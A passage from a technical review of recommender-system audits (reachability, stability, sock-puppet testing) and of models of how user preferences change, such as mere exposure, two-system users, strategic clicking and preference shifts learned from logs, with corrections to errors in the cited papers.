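Finding the best action could be slow, because even ten ratings allow a vast number of combinations. Soft-max selection avoids this. Maximising a probability is the same as minimising its negative logarithm, which here is

$$-\log P(i) = \log \sum_j e^{\beta s_j} - \beta s_i$$

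While the item embeddings stay fixed, each score is a constant plus a weighted sum of the ratings the user can change. The first term is then a convex (bowl-shaped) function of those ratings, and it stays convex after subtracting the second term, which is linear. Any low point of a convex function is its lowest point, so standard software can find the best action without trying every alternative. This saves a lot of computation in an audit, which repeats the calculation for many pairs of users and items. A dataset with 6,040 users and 3,706 films has about 22 million pairs. The method requires ratings that can take any value in a range. If people can only give whole stars, the true maximum may be lower than the one the method finds.

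Two measures summarize these numbers. Discovery is the share of candidate items that a user could see with a probability above some threshold. A natural threshold is the item's probability under purely random selection. Availability in this 2021 paper is an item's average probability across users, but in the 2019 paper it was the percentage of items that anyone could reach, so the two papers' availability figures aren't comparable.

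Curmei and colleagues audited models trained on film ratings, music listening and news clicks. When recommendations were less random, fewer films had a better-than-chance maximum probability of being recommended, but more had a maximum above 5%, and lift was higher throughout. Some of the highest lifts mean little, because with very little randomness the starting probability is so small that almost any gain produces a very large lift.

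The type of model mattered too. Besides the embedding method, usually called matrix factorisation, they tested a nearest-neighbour model, which predicts a film's rating from the user's ratings of similar films. Matrix factorisation gave users more lift on average, and it made little difference which ratings they could change. In the nearest-neighbour model, editing old ratings worked best. Feeds often let people react only to what comes next, but in this model rating the next films in line hardly worked at all, because those films resemble each other and their ratings affect only predictions for similar films.

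They also asked whether users' behaviour could explain why popular films dominate the recommendations. They correlated each film's average rating with its availability, first with no strategic action by users and then with availability at its best possible value. For matrix factorisation the correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.57, so different behaviour could weaken the pattern. For the nearest-neighbour model it barely changed, from 0.95 to 0.94, so that model would favour highly rated films whatever its users did.

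### Does control cost accuracy?

Curmei and colleagues argue that it needn't. Their construction adds one number to every film's embedding, chosen so that all the embeddings have the same length, and gives every user a zero in that position. The predictions stay the same because the extra number is multiplied by zero. The films now all lie on a sphere, so none is an average of the others. In the example, the fifth film becomes roughly (0.3, 0.3, 0.91), while the other four get a zero in third place. For a user who moved to (0, 0, 1), the fifth film would score 0.91 and the others would score 0.

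The user still needs ratings that lead there, and in the example only the fifth film points in the third direction, so rating the other four would never move anyone towards it. The proof rules out such cases by requiring the rateable films to span every direction. Curmei (2024), in *Feedback Driven Dynamics in Socio-Algorithmic Systems*, claims that any set of films with distinct embeddings is enough if it has one more film than the original number of dimensions. The example shows that this is false, since (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0) are distinct but leave the third direction out of reach. The proof also lets people give ratings of any size, whereas real scales stop at around five stars. It shows that accurate predictions don't *force* items out of reach, but how much control a service could add in practice, with its actual films and rating scale, still has to be measured.

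### What people could do and what they will do

Maximum reachability gives the best case for a user who knows exactly what to do. Expected reachability averages the probability over the actions people are likely to take, so computing it requires a user model.

The two can be very far apart. Suppose a recommender chooses among 101 items. It picks the top-scoring one 90% of the time and otherwise picks at random from the other 100. If exactly one action would bring a certain documentary to the top, the documentary's probability is 0.9 for anyone who takes that action. For everyone else it is 0.1 ÷ 100 = 0.001. Maximum reachability is 0.9 and the lift is 900, which looks like excellent control. But if only 1% of users take the action, expected reachability is

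$$0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.99 \times 0.001 \approx 0.01$$

If 10% took it, the answer would be about 0.09. The recommender is the same in both cases, so we can't tell which answer is right by inspecting it.

A low maximum is therefore much more informative than a high one. If even a perfect strategist can't get an item, ordinary users can't either. A high maximum may depend on a combination of ratings that nobody would think of. Dean and colleagues warned in 2019 that if the assumed difficulty of an action doesn't match real behaviour, the analysis may lend "an appearance of fairness without substance".

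Software may narrow this gap by finding the right action for people. *AgentRecommender* (2026) describes an agent that explores a provider's recommender on the user's behalf, with only an ordinary user's access, to find items that meet the user's own requirements. In experiments with films, music and online shopping, the agent met requirements that the providers' recommenders did not. If many people used such agents, expected reachability could move closer to the maximum, but an audit would then have to treat the agent as part of the interface.

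### Several rounds, and other people's ratings

The 2019 and 2021 audits cover a single round, in which the user acts once and the system recommends once. *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (Sharma, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) extends reachability to several rounds in two ways. For future reachability, the user chooses a strategy for rating whatever appears over $k$ rounds, and each rating affects what appears next. The measure is the highest probability, under any strategy, that the target item is recommended at the end. Past reachability is the highest probability the target could have had today if the user had seen the same items in the last $k$ rounds but rated them differently.

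They illustrate the backward measure with a user whose feed is now full of cat videos. They conclude that the narrow feed does not violate the user's agency if rating those videos badly would have produced a more varied one. This seems too quick, because it shows that the user could have had a more varied feed, but not that the user could have known this while liking the videos.

Their larger addition is stability, which concerns how much *other* users can change someone's recommendations. For a user $i_1$ and another user $i_2$, one-round instability is

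$$\max_{f}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\, d\big(P(\mathbf{A}_{i_1} \mid i_2 \text{ rates by } f),\; P(\mathbf{A}_{i_1})\big) \right]$$

where $\mathbf{A}_{i_1}$ is what the system recommends to the first user, $f$ is the second user's rating strategy and $d$ is a distance between two sets of probabilities. Low instability means that nobody else's ratings can shift the first user's recommendations much. Someone with high reachability and low stability can steer the feed, but so can strangers, for instance sellers who game a shop's recommendations. A single reachability figure hides this.

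An auditor with full access to the model can calculate both measures by following gradients, the directions in which small changes in ratings help most. An auditor without that access can raise and lower ratings slightly and observe how the recommendations change. In tests on MovieLens data, the second method found some gains in reachability, though smaller ones than the first, and the two methods agreed on stability.

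Sharma and colleagues also propose a shortcut for measuring instability in matrix factorisation, claiming that the worst case always involves ratings at the ends of the scale. Their proof wrongly treats soft-max probabilities as convex, when they rise in an S-shape. The conclusion still holds when the other user changes a single rating, because moving one score further from its starting point always shifts the probabilities further. When the other user changes several ratings at once, an auditor should check the conclusion before relying on it.

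In the experiments, users had more reachability over five rounds than over one, but their recommendations were less stable. Matrix factorisation offered more reachability and less stability than a recurrent neural network, which reads a user's history as a sequence. Under matrix factorisation, most pairs of users had instability close to zero or close to one, meaning that one user could change the other's recommendations either very little or almost completely. An average over all pairs would therefore describe few of them.

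The paper is inconsistent about randomness. In the experiments, less randomness went with higher lift and, on average, more stability. Yet Sharma and colleagues write in their list of contributions that randomness helps stability, and in their conclusion that it raises reachability. The experimental results are more reliable than these statements. The inconsistency may come partly from mixing measures, since in the 2021 audit randomness raised average reachability but lowered lift.

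### Auditing feeds from outside

To do these calculations, an auditor must be able to inspect the model or at least feed it arbitrary ratings. Commercial platforms rarely allow either, so auditors instead run sock puppets (automated accounts that behave like users) and record what the platform shows them.

The software in *AutoLike* (2025) comes close to calculating reachability on a live feed. It learns by trial and error which interactions steer TikTok towards chosen content, receiving a reward when that content appears. A successful search proves that the content is reachable, but after a failed one the content may be unreachable or the software may have missed the right sequence of interactions, so outside audits give only a lower bound on what users can reach. *Can We Steer the Black-Box?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard test of a related property, "controllability",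 in which several AI agents together probe how well a recommender responds to explicit guidance.

The set of allowed actions is also harder to define than it looks. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier sock-puppet studies over five months and found that the situation had changed considerably in three years. Data released under European privacy law suggested that TikTok may ignore explicit actions in some audit set-ups, and following an account on the website seemed to have no effect even for accounts that weren't bots. An auditor who counts every button on the screen as an allowed action may therefore overstate what users can do.

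*When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) offers a way to test TikTok's feed controls one by one. It clones a sock puppet in the mobile app, so that several accounts share the same history, and then compares different controls across the copies. This estimates what the same user would have seen after a different action. Some users report that "Not Interested" fails to stop unwanted videos, and clones are well suited to checking such complaints. Even if a control has a measurable effect, though, that effect may be much smaller than people expect.

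Large recommenders also have several stages. On X, for example, a post can't appear unless it is among the candidates gathered at the start, however well it would have scored. *FunnelAudit* (2026) examines a recommender with several routes for finding candidates and traces why *Mary Poppins* missed one user's top ten. Switching off one suspect route changed nothing by itself, but doing so after another change to the system brought the film in. An audit of a single scoring model, or of one stage at a time, would have missed this interaction.

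### When the person changes

Reachability assumes that a user's ratings can change while their tastes stay fixed. Two feeds that give a user the same maximum reachability for every film would score equally, even if one of them left the user with no interest in half of the films after a year.

More reachability isn't always better for the person, either. A man trying to give up gambling gains little from knowing that he could fill his feed with football odds. He would want to know how far he can lower the probability of seeing them. The same model can compute this. The logarithm of a soft-max probability is shaped like an upside-down bowl, so it is lowest when each adjustable rating is at its minimum or maximum. With five ratings, there are only 32 such combinations to check.

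Even that answer covers only what he could do next, and leaves open whether he will still want to do it in March.

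## Writing a user model from psychological findings

To predict whether someone will still want an item later, a researcher needs equations for how that person's preferences change. One source is experimental psychology, which has long studied how repetition, reward and time affect what people like.

### Four steps, three of them taken

Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, proposed a procedure for building such models:

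1. State a psychological effect and review the evidence for it.
2. Turn the effect into an equation.
3. Work out, by mathematics or simulation, what ratings would look like if the equation were true.
4. Test those predictions on data from a working recommender, and revise the equation if they fail.

They took the first three steps for three effects and marked the last "not performed". They also say that they don't claim the models fit real data well. (Leqi and others later tested a simpler assumption, that tastes don't change at all, on people reading comics, and found it violated.)

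In all three models, a person's preferences at time $t$ are an embedding $\mathbf{x}_t$, each item has a fixed embedding $\mathbf{v}$, and the person's rating of an item is the product of the two plus noise. The models treat seeing an item and consuming it as the same, and people in them have preferences even about things they have never come across.

### Mere exposure

People tend to like things more the more often they meet them. In a well-known case from 1968, someone attended a course at Oregon State University hidden in a black bag, and the other students were hostile at first but friendly later. Curmei and colleagues write the effect as

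$$\mathbf{x}_{t+1} = \mathbf{x}_t + \gamma\,(\mathbf{v}_t - \mathbf{x}_t)$$

where $\mathbf{v}_t$ is the item shown and $\gamma$ is a rate between 0 and 1. Each exposure closes a fraction $\gamma$ of the remaining distance between the person and the item. At a rate of 0.1, 90% of the distance remains after one exposure and $0.9^{10} \approx 35\%$ after ten, so ten exposures to the same item close 65% of it.

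The equation doesn't always produce the effect. After an exposure, the user's rating of the item is $(1-\gamma)$ times the old rating plus $\gamma$ times the item's squared length. The rating therefore rises only if it was below that squared length. For example, a user at (2, 0) rates an item at (1, 0) as 2. After one exposure at a rate of 0.1, the user is at (1.9, 0) and rates the item 1.9. A football fanatic would become slightly less keen on football after seeing a mildly football-related clip, which is not what the psychologists found.

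In one of the experiments most relevant to recommenders, people repeatedly saw pictures of invented products in different proportions. Each further exposure raised their rating of a shape's attractiveness by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, but by only 0.03 when the display drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was. The rate in the equation could therefore depend on context, and Curmei and colleagues suggest raising it when someone is playing music in the background.

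### Hedonic adaptation

After a change for better or worse, people's happiness tends to drift back to where it was. In the equation for this effect, preferences return to a fixed baseline $\mathbf{b}$:

$$\mathbf{x}_{t+1} = \mathbf{x}_t + \gamma\,(\mathbf{b} - \mathbf{x}_t)$$

The item shown doesn't appear, so the drift is the same whatever the recommender does.

| What people experienced | Fall in reported enjoyment, on a 100-point scale |
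|---|---|
| A song, from ten seconds in to one minute in | 15 |
| A painting, over three viewings of 15 seconds | about 12 |
| An image, over six viewings of 10 seconds | 1.75 to 7.75, larger for images with more sentimental value |
| A sticker on an everyday object, over three days | 4.5 |

These results fit the equation only loosely. People in the experiments tired of the current item, but the equation moves preferences back to a baseline, so someone whose preference starts below it would come to like the item more. A model of boredom would instead push preferences away from the latest item. The experiments also lasted from a minute to a few days, while a study of agency usually needs to cover months.

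Three viewings of a painting lowered enjoyment by about 12% of its scale, which also conflicts with the evidence for mere exposure. At 0.2 points each, three extra exposures would raise a rating by 0.6 points, or 10% of the span of a seven-point scale. The experiments measured different things, so the results can both be right. But a modeller deciding how repetition affects a film fan can find evidence for effects of about the same size in either direction.

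The effects can also be combined. Suppose someone starts at their baseline and keeps seeing one item, with a mere-exposure rate of 0.1 and a pull of 0.05 back to the baseline. They stop moving when the two pulls balance:

$$0.1\,(\mathbf{v} - \mathbf{x}) + 0.05\,(\mathbf{b} - \mathbf{x}) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \mathbf{x} = \tfrac{2}{3}\mathbf{v} + \tfrac{1}{3}\mathbf{b}$$

So they end up two thirds of the way from the baseline to the item, however long the exposure lasts. If the recommender then drops the item and nothing else pulls on them, half of the shift is gone after about 14 steps. With the mere exposure effect alone, the person would move all the way to the item and stay there until something else moved them. The baseline pull is therefore one of the most important numbers in the model for a study of lasting influence, but the experiments above don't provide a value for it.

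### Operant conditioning and the sign of a surprise

In operant conditioning, animals and people learn from consequences, doing more of what has been rewarded and less of what has been punished. Most of the evidence comes from animals, such as B. F. Skinner's rats, which learned to press a button for food. The study closest to a recommender setting that Curmei and colleagues found was a simulated shopping experiment, in which many participants moved to whichever of two online shops had the better prices or delivery terms. They acknowledge that operant conditioning describes changes in behaviour and that applying it to preferences is an extra assumption.

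In their version, a person's preferences respond to surprise. Content that is better than expected pulls preferences towards it, and content that is worse pushes them towards its opposite:

$$\mathbf{x}_{t+1} = \mathbf{x}_t + \gamma\,|s_t|\,\big(\text{sign}(s_t)\,\mathbf{v}_t - \mathbf{x}_t\big)$$

The surprise $s_t$ compares the current rating $r_t$ with $\bar r_t$, an average of past ratings in which recent ones count more. The paper prints it as

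$$s_t = \arctan(\bar r_t - r_t)$$

and this has the wrong sign. If someone expects 0.2 and rates an item 0.7, the printed formula gives about −0.46, so a pleasant surprise would put them off. The text describes the opposite, and so does its account of the simulations, in which a first item that the person likes pulls them closer. The formula should be $\arctan(r_t - \bar r_t)$. The simulations probably used the right sign and only the printed line is wrong, but the line is unchanged in Curmei's 2024 thesis, so anyone who copies it from either source will build a user who flees whatever they enjoy.

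Curmei and colleagues also misstate the range of the arctangent, which maps surprise to between −1.57 and 1.57, not between −1 and 1. The error is harmless at their rate of 0.1, because a single step still covers at most 16% of the distance. At rates above 0.64, a large enough surprise would move the person past the target. Multiplying the arctangent by $2/\pi$ would give the stated range.

Even with both corrections, disappointment changes preferences more than delight does. For example, a person at (0.8, 0) rates an item at (1, 0) as 0.8. If they expected 0.3, the surprise is +0.46 and their preference rises to about 0.81. If they expected 1.3, the surprise is −0.46 and their preference falls to about 0.72. The fall is nine times the rise because the person was already close to the item and far from its opposite. Curmei and colleagues noticed this asymmetry in their simulations and doubt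 that real users show it.

### What each model does under different recommenders

For the third step, Curmei and colleagues ran simulated users with several recommenders. A greedy recommender always shows the item with the highest predicted rating, a random one doesn't use the predictions, and a soft-max one is in between. Each recommender receives only ratings and updates its estimate of the user after each one.

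| Effect | Greedy | Random | Soft-max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mere exposure | Preferences settle on the item that keeps coming back | Preferences hover near zero, close to indifference | Preferences wander among the items and are stronger when the recommender is less random |
| Hedonic adaptation | Return to baseline | Return to baseline | Return to baseline |
| Operant conditioning | Preferences swing between enthusiasm and boredom | Preferences keep a moderate strength, without a regular cycle | Preferences usually swing, more widely and more often when the recommender is less random |

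The entry for operant conditioning under a random recommender follows from the corrected equation; Curmei and colleagues report the other results. With random items, expectations stay near zero, so the person's tastes move toward items they like and away from items they dislike. Both effects strengthen the person's existing tastes, up to a point.

The swings under the greedy recommender occur because expectations lag behind experience. A good first item is a pleasant surprise, so the person likes it more, the recommender shows it again, and the next rating is even higher. Expectations eventually catch up. Then a little noise makes one rating lower than expected, the preference drops, and because expectations are still high, the next rating falls even further short. The person loses all interest until the memory of better experiences has faded and something else surprises them. Curmei and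 colleagues know of no such cycle in the psychological literature. They suggest that psychologists may never have studied a stimulus like a soft-max recommender, or that the equation may be wrong.

The result for mere exposure under a random recommender is also odd. Psychological evidence suggests that someone who sees a bit of everything should come to like everything more. In the model, they become nearly indifferent to everything, because the simulated items average out to zero and anyone who likes an item must dislike its opposite. This comes from the way embeddings represent taste, but a researcher could easily mistake it for a finding about variety.

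Still, the models make different predictions that a platform could check. Under a soft-max recommender, mere exposure implies fairly steady ratings even as the content changes, while operant conditioning implies ratings that rise and fall. The patterns were similar when the recommender had access to the person's true preferences, so they come mainly from changes in the user rather than the recommender's mistakes. Researchers can sometimes derive such patterns without simulating every click. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) does this for a recommender that treats users' preferences as fixed even though they change. It replaces the random interactions between recommender and users with a deterministic system that describes how they evolve on average.

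### Preferences that grow without limit

A small change to the mere-exposure equation gives a very different forecast. Suppose each exposure adds a tenth of the item's embedding to the person's preferences, instead of closing a tenth of the gap. For someone who starts at zero and keeps seeing an item of length 1, the ratings are:

| Exposures | Closing a tenth of the gap | Adding a tenth each time |
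|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 10.00 |

After one exposure nobody could tell the two rules apart, and after ten it would take good data. After a hundred, a simulated user under the additive rule likes the item ten times as much as a user under the other rule, and that preference is still growing. A study that used the additive rule would therefore find that repeated recommendations radicalise people, whatever the data from the first few exposures looked like.

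Curmei and colleagues criticise a 2019 model by Jiang and others, in which repeated recommendation leads to unbounded preferences. They consider this prediction a reason to doubt the equation, because nobody's interest in one kind of content is unlimited. They also object to a 2021 model by Kalimeris and others, in which the recommender's estimate of someone's taste changes that taste directly, whereas a real recommender can influence people only through what it shows them. They note that audits of real platforms have not found extremism as strong as such models imply.

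They prove that their own three equations, alone or mixed, keep preferences within a region fixed by the person's starting point, the items and the items' opposites. (The proof leaves out the baseline, which has to be in that region too, and it relies on the incorrect range for surprise.)

Unbounded preferences can still be a problem when the choice rule turns them into probabilities. Under the usual logistic rule, preferences of 10 and 20 both mean a near-certain click, so the person ends up choosing one kind of thing almost every time, which Curmei and colleagues also consider implausible. Their mere-exposure user comes close to this under a greedy recommender, with tastes that settle on a single item. Bounding preferences therefore rules out one kind of bad model, but a model with bounded preferences can still be wrong about people.

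### Users who stay longer than they want to

The equations so far give each person a single set of preferences. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) instead model a user with two decision-makers. "System 1" is impulsive and reacts only to the item at hand. "System 2" looks ahead, and the paper treats its preferences as the person's real ones. In the paper's example, a guest who empties a bowl of crisps may love crisps, or may be hoping that the host won't refill the bowl.

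After each item, system 1 wants another with probability $p$, called the content's moreishness. If it does, the person carries on without deciding anything. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to leave. System 2 stays interested after each item with probability $q$ and gets an average value $V$ from each item while its interest lasts. Each item also uses time the person could have spent on something else, which would have been worth $W$.

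On average, system 2 wants $1/(1-q)$ items. Once it has had enough, the person still can't leave until an item fails to hook system 1, which takes another $p/(1-p)$ items on average. The expected session length and its net value to the person are therefore

$$\text{length} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \text{value} = \frac{V - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

If the value would be negative, system 2 doesn't open the app at all. With $q = 0.8$, $V = 3$ and $W = 1$, the person wants five items, and moreishness has these effects:

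| Moreishness $p$ | Session length | Value to the person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 (the person quits) | 0 |

A platform that measured only session length would see steady improvement until the person suddenly quit altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can change only moreishness, the level that maximises session length leaves the person with no value. This happens even though the platform in their model is trying to make people happy and takes long sessions as a sign that it has succeeded.

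No amount of session-length data can reveal the mistake, because the formulas give every session length the same probability when $p$ and $q$ are swapped. A person with $q = 0.8$ and $p = 0.6$ wants 5 items, stays for 6.5 and gets a value of 8.5. With $q = 0.6$ and $p = 0.8$, the person wants only 2.5 items and gets a value of 1, but still stays for 6.5.

Kleinberg and colleagues propose asking people how satisfied they were after a session and comparing their answers with the session's length. If $q$ is larger than $p$, satisfaction eventually rises with length, because a long session usually means that the person was still interested. If $p$ is larger, satisfaction eventually falls. A platform could also ask people how long they had meant to stay, since the extra time they spent depends only on $p$.

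The model describes the ability to decline better than the mere-exposure equation does, because it represents the moments when someone would leave if the choice were theirs. But it makes strong assumptions. It assumes that system 2 correctly judges what a visit will be worth before opening the app, and people who keep returning to a feed they regret may not predict this well. Nothing the person sees changes $p$, $q$ or $V$ later, so the model can't show a habit forming. Treating system 2 as the real person is also a value judgment. Someone who planned to read about pensions and got absorbed in videos of owls may not feel that anything went wrong.

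A gap between engagement and value can also arise without inner conflict. In the same model, content that holds people's interest longer but gives them less value per item can raise engagement and lower total value even if system 1 does nothing, as when a series of long tutorials replaces one short video. In *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes and Kanoria, 2024), the gap comes from differences between users. Most prefer popular content, a minority prefer niche content, and the platform doesn't know at first which group each user belongs to.

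### Users who click to steer

Other people know what they want but click on something else to influence later recommendations. Suppose someone enjoys a cat video but believes that watching it will fill their feed with cat videos. Watching is worth 1 now. Each later slot is worth 0.5 if it shows a cat video and 0.7 if the feed stays mixed. Watching therefore lowers the value of each later slot by 0.2, so anyone who looks more than five slots ahead should skip the video. Their viewing history then shows no interest in cat videos, even though they still enjoy them.

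*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) defines a naive user as one who picks whatever behaviour is best for the current item. A strategic user picks a way of behaving that maximises total enjoyment over $T$ steps, given a possibly mistaken belief about how the algorithm works. If $T = 1$, the two behave identically. So if people's behaviour changes with what they believe about the algorithm, or with how long they expect to use it, some of them must be strategic.

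To test this, Cen and colleagues built a music player, recruited 750 people and analysed data from 657 of them. Each person had two five-minute sessions in which they could like, dislike, skip or replay songs. The player always chose songs at random, so any difference between groups came from what people had been told. The researchers told half the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and the rest that the study was about the general population's taste. Before the second session, a third of the participants were told that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, another third were told that it would give more weight to listening time, and the rest received no new information.

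| What people were told | Change compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Likes and dislikes matter more | 2.9 more likes and dislikes |
| Listening time matters more | 3.0 fewer likes and dislikes |
| You will get personal recommendations | 3.6 more likes and dislikes, 3.0 more skips within five seconds, 6.9 more clicks on the player's other controls |

People in the "likes" group rated 11.7 songs on average, about 1.8 times as many as the 6.4 rated by people in the "listening time" group (the abstract says 1.9 times). People who expected recommendations also spent less time on each song, as if they were training the system instead of enjoying the music.

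Participants may simply have done what they thought the experimenters wanted. Cen and colleagues give two good replies. People who expected recommendations used the player's other controls more, though nobody had mentioned those controls, and people told about listening time cut back on likes, which their instructions didn't mention either. Cen and colleagues also claim that the "likes" group significantly changed how much its listening times varied, but in their own analysis this effect was not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

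It is harder to explain why the two kinds of information didn't clearly reinforce each other. If people adjust their clicks to get better recommendations, knowing how the algorithm works should matter most to those who will receive recommendations. Cen and colleagues found no clear sign of this, which they call surprising. They think people may carry over habits from real platforms even when nothing is at stake. That is plausible, but someone who likes songs out of habit, because likes usually help, is much less calculating than the strategic user they define.

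In a survey afterwards, participants described steering real platforms by browsing privately, keeping several accounts, or giving a thumbs-up to a song they hated to hear more of its genre. About 47% clearly reported doing something like this. That figure is rough, because Cen and colleagues had ChatGPT classify the answers in ten separate runs and the standard deviation was 19 percentage points.

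The experiment is good evidence that people try to influence a recommender, but it can't show that they succeed, because the songs were random. To study whether they succeed, a researcher could model what people believe and how far they look ahead, then use the resulting actions to calculate expected reachability.

### Choosing a family

Suppose the man who is trying to give up gambling clicks on fewer and fewer football odds over a month. His interest may have faded, or he may be as tempted as ever and avoiding the clicks so that the feed will stop offering them. A model of preference dynamics fitted to his clicks would represent the decline as fading interest. To check, the platform could adapt the music experiment and tell a random half of such users that nothing they click today will affect later recommendations. Of the users told this, only those who had been avoiding odds to change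 their feed should click on more of them.

| Family | Main assumption | Choose it to study | Data needed beyond clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological effects | Behaviour reveals current preferences, and exposure or time changes them | Whether a feed shifts tastes over months | What people were shown, including what they ignored |
| Two-system users | Some choices go against what the person wants | Whether people can stop when they mean to | Intended session length, or satisfaction afterwards |
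| Strategic users | Tastes are stable, and people act on beliefs about the algorithm | Whether people can control what they see | What people believe about the algorithm |

The choice of model depends on the study's purpose as well as its topic. Dean and colleagues advise that a model for a simulator has to specify fully how users react, a model for monitoring a live system should use measurable quantities, and a model for anticipating harm should be simple enough to show what causes it. The mere-exposure equation suits a simulator well. Moreishness is easier to monitor because a platform can estimate it from a survey question.

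Real people probably fit more than one family. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models a user whose system 2 decides whether to engage with an item and whose system 1 decides for how long, while the algorithm learns from the result. The paper examines how far ahead system 2 must look to align the algorithm with the person's interests. Someone with the right preferences but little foresight would still train the feed to serve their impulses. But each added mechanism adds at least one parameter to estimate, and clicks alone were not enough to distinguish even $p$ from $q$.

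## Learning from interaction logs how preferences change

The equations in the last section require rates, such as how far one exposure shifts a person's taste, and psychology experiments rarely provide rates that apply to a feed. Platforms have logs of how millions of people responded to real slates, so a researcher could try to learn the preference dynamics from those. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to do this, so that platforms could estimate how a new recommender policy would change people's preferences before deploying it.

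### From choices to a belief about preferences

For each user, the method needs a sequence of slates and the item the user chose from each. The log doesn't record preferences, so the researcher has to infer them. In Dean and colleagues' terms, the slates and choices are the inputs and outputs of a dynamical system, and the preferences are its state.

Carroll and colleagues train a neural network to do this. It reads a person's slates and choices so far and outputs a belief about their next preferences, which is a probability for each set of tastes they might have. The researcher also assumes a choice rule, and together the belief and the choice rule predict the next choice:

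$$P(x_{t+1} \mid \text{history}, s_{t+1}) = \sum_{u} P(x_{t+1} \mid u, s_{t+1})\; P(u \mid \text{history})$$

Here $s_{t+1}$ is the next slate, $x_{t+1}$ is the item chosen from it and $u$ is a possible set of preferences. The first factor comes from the choice rule and the second from the network.

Suppose the next slate offers a football clip and a song. The network gives a 70% chance that the person now mainly likes football and a 30% chance that they mainly like music. They would pick the clip 90% of the time in the first case and 20% of the time in the second, so the predicted probability that they pick the clip is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. If they pick the song, the model gave their actual choice a probability of only 31%. Training adjusts the network to give higher probabilities, across the whole log, to the choices people actually made.

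The training data contains no labels for people's preferences, so the network can reduce its error only by outputting beliefs about preferences that the choice rule turns into accurate predictions of people's choices. Because those choices depend partly on how earlier slates changed people, the network has to learn the preference dynamics to predict well, even without an explicit equation for them.

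Carroll and colleagues considered learning the choice rule from the same data but thought this too difficult. The standard algorithm for learning both parts at once requires the researcher to know how many dimensions the user's hidden state has, and nobody knows this for real people. They add that assuming only the choice rule is an improvement, because the earlier work on preference shifts they knew of had assumed the full dynamics.

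### Simulating a policy that nobody has deployed

A researcher can then run the trained network forward under a different policy:

1. Give the network a user's real history, and get a belief about their next preferences.
2. Let the new policy pick a slate.
3. Calculate the probability of each choice, and draw one at random.
4. Add the slate and the simulated choice to the history, and return to step 1.

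Each run simulates one possible future for the person, and the forecast is the average over many runs. From the second round on, the network treats its own simulated choices as real data, so an early mistake can affect everything after it.

A forecast that starts from a person's current preferences also misses some of the harm already done. If last year's feed pushed someone to an extreme, the forecast may show little further change. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained a second network to infer the person's initial preferences from later choices, and a third to estimate how those preferences would have changed if a different policy had chosen the feed from the start.

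### The test on simulated users

Nobody can observe a real person's true preferences to check such a belief, so Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. They represented each user's preferences and each item as directions on a circle, and engagement was highest when the two directions matched. Users were more likely to choose items that suited their preferences, but how strictly they did so depended on where those preferences lay on the circle. Their preferences drifted towards whatever they expected future slates to satisfy. Users based this expectation on the latest slate and exaggerated what was common in it, so if one type of item was twice as common as another, they expected to see it eight times as often as the other.

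Carroll and colleagues trained the network on 7,500 of 10,000 histories, each ten steps long. On the other 2,500, it predicted the next preferences and choices about as well as an exact calculation that used the true dynamics. In another test, they simulated 1,000 users under a recommender that ignores the user and offers the full range of content, and the average drift in preferences looked much like the true one. This policy hadn't produced the training data, but it was an easy case because users in half of the training histories got its slate about 80% of the time.

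The network still did well when Carroll and colleagues gave it a wrong choice rule, with mistaken values for how strictly users followed their tastes, though larger mistakes made its estimates worse. Worse choice rules also led to worse predictions of held-out choices. Real logs contain choices, so a researcher could compare candidate rules by how well they predict held-out ones. However, the wrong rules differed from the true one only in those values, so the test doesn't show what happens when people choose in a way the researcher never considered.

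The estimates were less accurate for a policy that changed people a lot. Carroll and colleagues trained a recommender by trial and error to maximise long-run engagement, and it pushed the simulated users into one region of the circle. They then valued the items that those users chose according to three sets of tastes:

| Tastes used to value the chosen items | True value | Estimate from the learned model |
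|---|---|---|
| The users' tastes at the time | 7.49 | 5.58 |
| The tastes they started with | −0.08 | 1.28 |
| The tastes they would have had with random slates | −1.09 | 2.05 |

According to the true values, people enjoy what they choose, although those choices would have meant nothing to them at the start. The learned model predicted a milder change and got the sign of the last value wrong. That value is the hardest to estimate because it depends on what each person's preferences would have been with a different feed, and Carroll and colleagues found in a separate test that such estimates were less accurate than their others. The estimates were much closer for a policy they had trained to avoid large shifts (5.42, 5.57 and 3.88, against true values of 5.28, 6.21 and 4.57).

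They emphasise that the estimates keep the policies in the right order. This holds when comparing policies that shift people strongly with policies that don't, but if the three values are added up, the estimates put the two gentler policies tested in the wrong order. A platform could use such a model to flag a policy that is much worse than the others, but probably not to choose between similar ones.

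Two features made the test easier than a real study would be. First, neither of the rules Carroll and colleagues give for picking slates uses any information about the user, although they describe half of the training data as coming from a "goal-directed" policy. In effect, the training data came from a randomised experiment, whereas a real recommender chooses slates to suit each person. Second, the simulated users had to pick something from every slate, so the test could not measure the ability to decline. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding a "none of these" option to each slate, which would fix this if the log recorded when people chose nothing.

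### Many sets of preferences fit the same choices

Identifiability is whether the available data can distinguish between two user models. It is a particularly serious problem for models that include both preferences and choice rules. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) analyses this problem in general. It describes a person by a reward function $R$, which specifies what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which maps the reward function to behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour $\pi = p(R)$. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any preferences.

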